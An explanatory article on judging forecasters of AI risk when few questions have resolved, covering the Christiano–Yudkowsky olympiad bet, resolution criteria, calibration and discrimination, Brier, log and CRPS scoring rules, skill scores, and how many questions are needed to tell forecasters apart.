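# Judging forecasters of AI risk when few questions have resolved and their outcomes are correlated

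## What it takes to judge a forecaster

Forecasters of AI risk assign probabilities to events ranging from an AI model reaching a given score on a mathematics test to human extinction. Judging a forecaster means comparing their past forecasts with what happened, then deciding how much to rely on the forecasts that are still open. Economists have long done this with forecasts such as those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Forecasters of AI risk are harder to judge because many of their most important forecasts concern events decades away, and the forecasts that have already come due depended heavily on the same thing, how fast language models improved.

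The choice between forecasters matters because they disagree so widely. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a gap of more than a hundredfold. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, estimates that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. They hardly converged. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion in a larger contest also left both sides roughly where they began. If argument does not settle the matter, a reader may turn to track records.

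### One question, from wording to outcome

A forecasting question is a statement about the future with written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding its outcome. A question resolves when its outcome is known and recorded.

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for an event about which their views of AI progress gave different predictions. They found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) defines the event as an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests being able to win gold in it under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later took as exactly 16%.

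The wording was ambiguous, which led to a dispute on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve "yes" if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders argued over whether a model finished in early 2025 could count by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. One side cited Yudkowsky's phrase about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and the other cited the words "built before the IMO". Christiano eventually joined the thread and ruled that only the 2025 contest still counted.

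In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The market resolved "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

Other questions about the same contest came out differently. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no" because both companies had used unreleased models. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a contract on the betting site Polymarket, named two prize websites as its source for the outcome, and in the last recorded trades a "yes" share cost about a tenth of a cent. A forecaster who correctly predicted what happened in July 2025 could still have lost money because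 of a contract's resolution terms.

The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting site, advise question writers to define their terms, name a public source that will still exist when the question resolves, decide borderline cases in advance and provide a fallback if the source disappears. The guidelines also borrow a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether it came true. The question "Will an AI show a goal that its makers did not give it?" fails this test because there is no agreed way to tell such a goal from one they did give it. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* adds that a question's headline should be neither broader nor narrower than its criteria, a rule that the Polymarket contract broke.

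Vague criteria can also hide a disagreement. The sceptics and the concerned group in the institute's project gave nearly the same probability, 90% and 88%, that AI systems would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but Karger suspects the two groups pictured different things.

Tight criteria make a question easier to resolve, but the event they specify may bear only loosely on the dispute. Christiano described the olympiad bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Although the question resolved cleanly, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result carried little information about AI progress, because the five problems that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far beyond any system.

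### Kinds of question and kinds of forecaster

The olympiad bet was a yes/no question, so a forecast for it is a single probability. A forecast for a numeric question is a range of values with probabilities attached, though reports often give only the median, the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest among experts and skilled forecasters, participants forecast the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The skilled forecasters' median was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50; the price turned out to be $7.50. How surprised the participants should have been also depends on how wide their ranges were, which the medians don't show.

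A date question works like a numeric one, except that the event may never happen. It also contains many yes/no questions, because a probability distribution over years implies a probability that the event happens by, say, the end of 2025. These forecasts can change a lot before they resolve. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces one crowd's median date for an olympiad gold, which was 2043 as of July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Anyone scoring that crowd must decide which of its forecasts to score.

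The reasons to trust a forecast depend on who made it. Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in a forecasting tournament, originally the Good Judgment Project. Their record comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolved within months. Domain experts know the subject but were not selected for past accuracy. A crowd forecast combines many people's judgments, for example as the median of their answers or the price in a betting market, so individual errors partly cancel.

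AI systems are the newest forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, up to May, Metaculus's professional forecasters were still beating individual bots on questions about future events. By July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described the best people and the best bots as too close to tell apart. One of those bots answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8. At that price, an AI system can end the shortage of forecasts by quickly answering hundreds of questions, but there will still be few outcomes to score them against.

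### Calibration and discrimination

The share of questions a forecaster "got right" is a poor measure because it depends on how hard the questions were. Calibration and discrimination are more useful. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 60% of the events given a 60% probability occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

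Suppose three invented forecasters, Ada, Ben and Cleo, answer the same ten yes/no questions, and four of the ten events happen.

| Questions | Outcome | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | happened | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| 4–5 | did not happen | 40% | 60% | 5% |
| 6 | happened | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 7–10 | did not happen | 40% | 20% | 5% |

Ada gave all ten events a 40% chance and four happened, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one question from another. Ben is also calibrated, since three of his five 60% events and one of his five 20% events happened. He discriminates too, giving an average of 50% to the events that happened and 33% to the others. Cleo gave every event that happened a higher probability than any that didn't, but her probabilities are far too low. They add up to 1.5 expected events, and four happened.

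Counting any forecast above 50% as a "yes" would give Ben seven right answers and Ada and Cleo six each, but it would hide the useful pattern in Cleo's forecasts. A reader who trusted that pattern could raise her numbers and get excellent forecasts.

Ten questions are too few, though, to trust either that result or Ben's neat record. Even if his probabilities were exactly right and the questions were independent, he would hit both targets, three out of five and one out of five, only about one time in seven. In most runs of ten questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks somewhat miscalibrated.

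### Why one outcome settles little

A reader learns even less from a single outcome. An event with a true probability of 8% happens about one time in twelve, so the olympiad gold did not refute Christiano's 8% forecast. But Yudkowsky had given the gold twice that probability, so a reader who began by weighting the two men equally would, by the standard rule for updating beliefs, now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

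Christiano published those two factors as advice to readers, then withdrew the advice. He conceded that neither man had thought carefully about the question, and a bet between two people's quick guesses is weak evidence about the larger theories behind them. One commenter proposed a factor of 1.05 instead of 2. Christiano had also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and in 2025 neither company's model solved it.

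Luck still affects rankings over a whole season of questions. In each Metaculus Cup, people and bots forecast about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten compared the spring 2026 results with the standings partway through the summer and found that two humans and two AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, while the bot that had finished third was in fortieth place.

### Late outcomes and shared causes

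The obvious remedy is to collect more outcomes, and for AI risk there are two obstacles.

Questions about catastrophe resolve late or never. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 cannot resolve "no" until 2100, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to record a "yes". Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence. If the concerned group's 20% were spread evenly over the 75 years from 2025, five uneventful years would have a probability of nearly 99% on their view and almost 100% on the sceptics', so they should shift a reader's odds towards the sceptics by little more than 1%. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty when they looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve, in Christiano's words, "before the end of days". Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had resolved when the Forecasting Research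 Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and the next batch comes due in 2030.

The AI questions that do resolve tend to have correlated outcomes. Four of those 38 concerned AI results on the olympiad and three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. AI did better than most participants had expected on all four. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. The experts were closer on average, but someone who believed in 2022 that language models were about to improve quickly, and knew nothing else, would have done well on every question. The four results may therefore be little more than one piece of evidence in the experts' favor. A group of questions whose outcomes depend on a shared cause is called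 a cluster, and the design effect is the factor by which correlation within clusters inflates the variance of an average score.

### Three uses of a track record

How much these shortages matter depends on what the reader wants from the record.

The least demanding use of forecasters' scores is ranking people. Even so, a higher score on a given set of questions doesn't show that someone is the better forecaster unless the gap is too large for luck to explain. On the tournament's resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

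To weight people's current forecasts by skill, the reader must also know roughly how large the difference in skill is and have some reason to think it will persist on new questions. The weighted forecast should also be more accurate than the plain median, which treats everyone alike. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. If a record contains too little evidence to show that unequal weights would do better, it gives no reason to abandon the median.

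Trusting someone's view of long-run risk also requires evidence that accuracy over a year or two carries over to unprecedented events decades away. Forecasting Research Institute analysts describe the evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to AI or to long-range questions as limited. Among tournament participants, the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk was close to zero. This is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because 38 partly related questions measure skill poorly, and a poor measure would show little correlation even if a link existed. More short-run questions may not help much. Karger reports that in the project with 22 participants, the best question due by 2030 would be expected to close about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25.

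In an example from Astral Codex Ten, two of the forecasting bots gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, verified by cryptographic checks on data centres. The blogger supports such a treaty and set the numbers aside because the question was unlike those on which the bots had earned their reputation. The objection is reasonable, but anyone who dislikes a long-run forecast could equally raise it, whether the forecast is high or low.

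## Scoring a forecast against what happened

Using a track record starts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The two most common rules for yes/no questions are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best value is also 0, but it has no worst value, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

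In the olympiad bet, which ended with an AI gold, Christiano's 8% gets a Brier score of (0.08 − 1)² = 0.846 and Yudkowsky's 16% gets 0.706. Their log scores are −2.53 and −1.83. The difference, 0.69, is the natural logarithm of 2, because Yudkowsky gave the gold twice the probability Christiano did, and the result favours him by that factor. Over several independent questions, the log score differences add up to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcomes were under one forecaster's stated beliefs than under the other's.

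Brier published his score in 1950, looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The log score followed in 1952. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, now scores its users with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

### Why honest forecasts score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The Brier score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the forecaster expects

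q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The report does not affect the first term. The second term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only the honest report gives the lowest expected score.

For the log score, the forecaster expects

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it. The expected score therefore peaks only at p = q.

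A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if they would expect a worse one. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects to be right 60% of the time whether they report 51%, 60% or 99%. Accuracy is almost useless for AI risk, because it counts both the concerned group's 20% chance of catastrophe and the sceptics' 0.12% as "no".

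The same algebra gives the price of a wrong probability. Let q now stand for the true probability. Under the Brier score, the expected loss from reporting p instead of q is (p − q)², the squared error. Under the log score it is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A ten-point error costs 0.01 under the Brier score wherever it falls. Under the log score, reporting 60% when the truth is 50% costs 0.02, but reporting 1% when the truth is 11% costs 0.17. For small errors, as MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains, the log penalty grows in proportion to 1/(q(1 − q)), so it rises steeply towards both ends of the scale.

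Even a forecaster who knew every true probability would have a Brier score above 0. The perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance and 0.16 for one with a 20% chance. That difference of 0.07 comes from the difficulty of the questions, whereas wrongly forecasting 20% for the 10% event adds only 0.01 to the expected score. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated sets of 300 outcomes with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The median Brier score was 0.167 for perfect forecasts and 0.179 for forecasts with random errors of up to 20 percentage points. Most of any Brier score comes from the questions and from chance, so a score such as 0.17 means little unless it can be compared with someone else's score on the same questions.

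### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score splits into parts that match calibration and discrimination. Sort the questions into groups that received the same probability. Let f be the share of all the events that happened, and for each group let fₖ be the share that happened and pₖ the probability the forecaster gave. Then

Brier score = f(1 − f) − average of (fₖ − f)² + average of (pₖ − fₖ)²,

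where the averages give each group weight in proportion to its number of questions. The first term is the base-rate variance, which depends only on the questions. The second measures discrimination, and the third measures miscalibration.

Four of the ten events that Ada, Ben and Cleo forecast happened, so the base-rate variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The frequencies in Ben's two groups, 0.6 and 0.2, are each 0.2 away from the overall rate of 0.4, so his discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. He is calibrated, so his miscalibration is zero.

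| | Base-rate variance | Discrimination (subtract) | Miscalibration (add) | Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| Ben | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.59 |
| Cleo | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.1975 | 0.1975 | −0.51 |

Cleo's low probabilities cost her most of the benefit of her perfect discrimination, but she still edges ahead of Ben.

Judging forecasters by calibration alone can be misleading. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine asking whether each of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to the rest. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, but their forecasts are more useful to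 anyone trying to predict the next pope. They also have the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better), because the gain in discrimination outweighs the loss in calibration.

### Numeric and date questions

The usual extension of the Brier score to numeric questions is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For any threshold, a forecast distribution implies a yes/no forecast: the probability that the result will be at or below that threshold. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of these forecasts over every threshold. If a forecaster gives a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result.

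Suppose two forecasters predict the best score, in per cent, that an AI model will reach on a mathematics benchmark by a certain date. Dana gives equal chances to 10, 15 and 20, and Eli gives equal chances to 5, 15 and 45. The result is 50. Both forecasts have a median of 15, so they would tie if only their medians were compared. Dana was certain that the result would be below every threshold between 20 and 50, so she receives the maximum penalty of 1 for each of those 30 points. The thresholds from 10 to 20 add 2.8, for a total of 32.8. Eli was equally certain only between 45 and 50, which adds 5 points. Eli's implied probability of a result below the threshold was two-thirds from 15 to 45, for a penalty of 4/9 per point, and one-third from 5 to 15, for a penalty of 1/9 per point. Eli's total is 19.4.

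The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that results on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition math problems, landed far in the right tail of the forecasters' distributions.

When scores are due on a date question, the event may not have happened yet. The scorer can still add up the Brier scores for the implied questions that have resolved, such as "will it happen by the end of 2024?" and "by the end of 2025?". This treats all later dates as a single outcome, "not yet", in both the forecast and the result. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* shows that censoring both in this way preserves strict propriety. The resulting score does not measure whether it was wiser to expect the event in 2040 or in 2090.

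When a forecaster sees two quite different futures, the CRPS can score an outcome between them as favorably as either one. If someone gives a 50% chance to an event happening in 2030 and 50% to 2050, their CRPS is 5 if it happens in 2030 and also 5 if it happens in 2040, a year they had ruled out. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, constructs cases in which a forecast gets its best CRPS from an outcome to which it gave no probability, because the outcome fell near the median. The log score has the opposite fault, since it gives no credit for a near miss. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* adds that in simulations the CRPS failed to detect important biases in experts' estimates.

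A CRPS for hydrogen prices is in dollars and one for a benchmark is in percentage points, so averaging them makes no sense without rescaling. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, introduced a version of the CRPS that does not depend on scale and applied their analysis to 6,761 expert forecasts. They also note that a scoring rule can reward honesty well without being a good measure of forecast quality.

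### Low probabilities

Many forecasts of AI risk lie below 5%, where the Brier and log scores differ most. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.4% chance and another gives it 3%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.001. If it does, their Brier scores are 0.992 and 0.941, which makes the two forecasts look almost equally bad, but their log scores are −5.5 and −3.5, a difference that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 7.5.

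If the true probability is 3%, a forecaster who says 0.4% on a hundred such questions adds a total of 0.068 to their expected Brier penalty, compared with saying 3%. A single forecast of 76% on a fair coin adds the same amount, compared with saying 50%. Under the log score, the hundred low forecasts add about 22 times as much to the expected penalty as the coin forecast.

Which error scores worse can also depend on the rule. The table shows the expected loss per question, relative to a forecaster who knows the true probability is 3% and reports it.

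| Forecast | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.0007 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | 0.0009 | 0.010 |

A forecaster who says 0.4% can beat one who says 6% under the Brier score but lose to them under the log score. Proper scoring rules all give the true probabilities the best expected score, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that they can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

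Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues against using the Brier score because it can favor a forecast that rules out a possible event. In his example, an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%. He calls the 0% forecast a disaster because the event happens fairly often. The same reversal occurs for an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Under the log score, the 0% forecaster's score becomes minus infinity as soon as the event happens. Until then, that forecaster leads under the log score too, and a 10% event has a 35% chance of not happening in ten independent questions. The wait is usually longer for rarer events, which limits how much the choice of scoring rule can help when the record is short.

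The log score's sensitivity is also its main drawback, because one bad forecast or typing mistake can decide a forty-question record. A forecaster who gives 0.1% to an event that happens loses 6.9 points, as much as someone who answers 50% on ten questions. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the same miss equals the penalty for four such answers.

Some forecasts in the 2022 tournament missed by a lot, and others may yet do so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win olympiad gold by the date one did, and domain experts gave 8.6%, so the experts' log score was better by 1.3. Another question, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters said 1% and the experts 9%. A "yes" would add 2.2 to the experts'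 lead, and a "no" would reduce it by 0.08. It would take about 26 such "no" outcomes to cancel one "yes".

The problem is worst for forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which are common on Good Judgment Open. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used the Brier score partly because any adjustment to make these forecasts usable under the log score would be arbitrary. The usual adjustment is a floor on the probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, considers a version of the log score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and shows that the floor makes the rule improper. Someone who believes an event has a 0.05% chance would lose nothing by reporting 0%, because the penalty is the same if the event happens and the score is slightly better if it doesn't. The floor therefore removes the incentive to report honestly at the probabilities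 where many sceptics of AI catastrophe place their forecasts.

### When common questions drown out rare ones

Average Brier scores can also mislead when a set mixes questions with different base rates. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 100 questions, 50 about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. Always stating the base rate gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 on the first half and 0.0475 on the second. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but states the base rate on the 50% questions averages (0 + 0.25)/2, or 0.125. Another forecaster states the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score, although the first would be far more valuable to someone worried about disasters.

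The second forecaster's skill is greater than it sounds. Getting from 0.25 to 0.15 could mean answering 82% or 18% each time and being right 82% of the time. Switching to the log score narrows the gap between the two forecasters but doesn't change their order. In that example, the averages are −0.35 for the first and −0.34 for the second. Low-probability questions contain little uncertainty to remove under any scoring rule. If a reader cares about rare events, scoring them separately is more useful than looking for a better formula.

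*Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes a real set of questions in which one question explained most of the variation in performance. Its author beat the crowd on most of the low-probability questions in the set but did badly on that one, which had an intermediate probability.

### Baselines and skill scores

A skill score compares a forecaster with a simple baseline. It is usually calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average Brier score to the baseline's, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect forecasts. When the baseline is the base rate, the skill score equals discrimination minus miscalibration, all divided by the base-rate variance, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) sets out. Ben's skill against the base rate is 0.04/0.24, or 17%. Against a constant forecast of 50%, it is 20%.

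For rare events, skill scores differ greatly between the two baselines. If 5% of the events in a class happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 5% chance has a skill of 81% against the 50% baseline and zero against the base rate. But the base rate is a demanding standard if the scorer computes it from the outcomes, since no one knew beforehand that four of Ben's ten events would happen. Many questions about AI lack a long history from which to estimate the base rate in advance.

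Other natural baselines for numeric questions are "no change", which assumes a quantity will stay where it is, and trend extrapolation, which assumes it will keep moving as it has. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in its 2022 tournament with both, and with a sample of educated members of the public. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the superforecasters and experts look very good against that baseline. Individually, however, they failed to beat either simple algorithm. The median of their forecasts did better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

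Those algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. The result is therefore a fair warning against paying for expertise on such questions, but a poor guide to questions about sudden change. When scores on an AI benchmark are rising fast, a baseline that predicts no change is very easy to beat. For a first-ever catastrophe, both algorithms would in effect predict that nothing will happen, and they would score very well every year until the catastrophe occurred.

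Comparing an individual with a crowd favors the crowd, because the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores. If two people give an event 20% and 60% and it doesn't happen, they score 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20. Their average forecast of 40% scores 0.16. Part of a crowd's advantage over its typical member therefore comes from averaging and would appear even if none of the members knew anything.

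Skill scores can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose a contest with one question divides each forecaster's Brier score by the score of a baseline forecast of 10%. The baseline scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so an error in the second case counts 81 times as much. A forecaster who thinks the event is 50% likely would then do best to report about 1%. Subtracting the baseline's score instead avoids this, because the forecaster can't affect the amount subtracted, so it doesn't change which forecast is best. MacKay doubts that any rescaling can make scores from different sets of events fairly comparable, which is why some sites adjust for the difficulty of each question.

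Even a change of scale can have this effect. ForecastBench, a running test of AI systems and people on future events, reports a Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the index when superforecasters stood at 70.6% and the best AI systems at 67.9%. The AI systems have since drawn roughly level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A reader pointed out that for one question the index is 100% minus the absolute error, so a forecaster scored this way who believes an event is 60% likely should report 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed that the index is not a proper rule and published a correction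 arguing that the ranking is unaffected. Taking a square root preserves the order of average Brier scores, so the index is a harmless way to display them, but it would be a bad basis for paying forecasters.

### Errors in resolution

The proofs that a scoring rule is proper assume that the recorded outcome is the true one, but sometimes it isn't. Paleka and colleagues cite disputed and mistaken resolutions on Polymarket, and an error rate of 1–5% when an AI system with a search engine resolved the questions.

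Small error rates in recording outcomes have large effects on low probabilities. If 2% of outcomes are flipped at random, an event with a true probability of 0.1% will be recorded as a "yes" 2.1% of the time. A forecaster who knows this will get the best expected score by reporting 2.1%, under both the Brier and log scores. Both rules still reward honest forecasts of what will be recorded, but here that forecast is 21 times the event's true probability.

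Mistaken resolutions hurt an honest forecaster much more under the log score. In this example, reporting the true 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0004 per question and the expected log score by 0.044. Paleka and colleagues show that when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best simple defence is to keep forecasts between 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1 minus that amount, where η is the error rate. With 2% errors, the lower limit is 3.8%. The average gain is tiny in their example because few of the questions have extreme probabilities. In a set of mostly rare events, mistaken resolutions could easily affect scores more than forecasting skill does.

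### Choosing a rule

The case for the Brier score is mostly practical. It is bounded, so it can handle forecasts of 0% and 100%, and one bad resolution cannot ruin a record. It also splits neatly into calibration and discrimination. The case for the log score is that it measures evidence directly and is the only smooth proper rule for numeric forecasts that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome, a property called locality. Questions with more than two answers show why locality appeals to people. In MacKay's example, two people forecast a football match that Brazil wins. One gave a Brazil win 55%, a draw 45% and a loss 0%, and the other gave them 50%, 30% and 20%. The second gets the better Brier score despite giving a lower probability to the win, because they spread the remaining probability more evenly.

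Du recommends always including the log score, while Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting it together with the Brier score and calibration. For AI risk, the log score is better for judging low probabilities when questions resolve unambiguously. The Brier score is safer when outcomes are disputable or forecasters have given probabilities of zero. A ranking that reverses between the two scores deserves little trust. Neither score, applied one question at a time, accounts for whether a forecaster expected the outcomes to be correlated.

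Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. They may still have reason to misreport if a contest rewards only the winner, and the better forecaster may still lose on a small number of questions. MacKay calculates that, over 100 questions that each have a true probability of 50%, someone whose probabilities are always ten points off has a 16% chance of beating a person who knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters are often closer in skill than these two. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, compared the Brier scores of FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. Using a method that allows for checking the results after every game, they needed about 10,000 games to establish that the betting odds were better.

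## Telling two forecasters apart with few questions

It took about 10,000 baseball games to tell FiveThirtyEight and the betting odds apart, because their forecasts were usually close and luck decides much of any one game. For each of the seven games of the 2019 World Series, their probabilities of a Washington win differed by 3 to 12 percentage points, according to figures that Choe and Ramdas reproduce. Forecasters of AI risk often disagree by more, which makes them easier to tell apart, but they have only tens of resolved questions.

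The usual way to calculate how many questions are needed to tell two forecasters apart assumes that the outcomes are independent. Questions with a shared cause carry less information, so the calculated numbers are minimums.

### The paired comparison

A natural way to compare two forecasters who have answered the same questions is to subtract one's score from the other's on each question. This removes much of the variation between questions, because a surprising outcome usually worsens both scores. If the n differences have standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is s/√n, which is how far chance would typically move that average from its long-run value.

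Dividing the average score difference by its standard error gives the t statistic. If the two forecasters are equally good, a t statistic beyond about ±2 occurs about 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call such a difference statistically significant. The test is only approximate when there are few questions or when a few extreme forecasts dominate the scores.

Cleo, the invented forecaster with perfect discrimination, beat Ben by 0.0025 in average Brier score over ten questions. The question-by-question differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.26, so the standard error is 0.26/√10 = 0.082 and the t statistic is 0.03. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −0.18 to 0.19. Cleo's lead is therefore almost no evidence that she is the better forecaster.

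In practice, a lead can also depend heavily on one question. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared them with Polymarket's prices on 16 US Senate races in November 2026. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, provisionally counting Alaska as a Democratic win. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner 52% and the market gave 43%. That race accounted for about two-fifths of the lead. If it had gone the other way, the gap would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

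### How many questions are enough

Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the true average difference is d and the standard deviation of the differences is s, the number of questions required is approximately

n = (z_a + z_b)² s² / d².

Here z_a is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_b is 0.84 for 80% power, so the first factor is about 7.85.

Suppose that every event in a set has a true probability of 70%, and that one forecaster says 70% each time while another says 60%. When an event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the first forecaster gains 0.07. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the first forecaster loses 0.13. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, and its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. The formula then gives

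n = 7.85 × 0.0084 / 0.0001 ≈ 660.

The log score gives a similar answer, about 690. The required number depends heavily on how wrong the second forecaster is:

| Second forecaster says | Average Brier gap | Standard deviation | Questions for 80% power | Power with 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.0025 | 0.046 | 2,640 | 6% |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.092 | 660 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.183 | 165 | 28% |
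| 30% | 0.16 | 0.367 | 41 | 79% |

Halving a forecaster's error quadruples the number of questions needed to tell the two forecasters apart. Forty questions are enough only if one forecaster is badly wrong, for instance by saying 30% when the true probability is 70%.

Backing whoever has the better score, without a significance test, does not solve the problem. With 40 questions, the forecaster who correctly says 70% has about a 70% chance of beating the one who says 60%, a 10% chance of tying and a 19% chance of losing.

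### Bosse's simulated contests

Real probabilities vary from question to question, and real forecasters make errors in both directions. Nikos Bosse, who worked for Metaculus, included both features in a simulation he published in the Metaculus Journal in January 2023. He drew 1,000 true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, generated an outcome from each, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. A perfect forecaster always reported the true probability. Four others reported it with random noise, each with more noise than the last.

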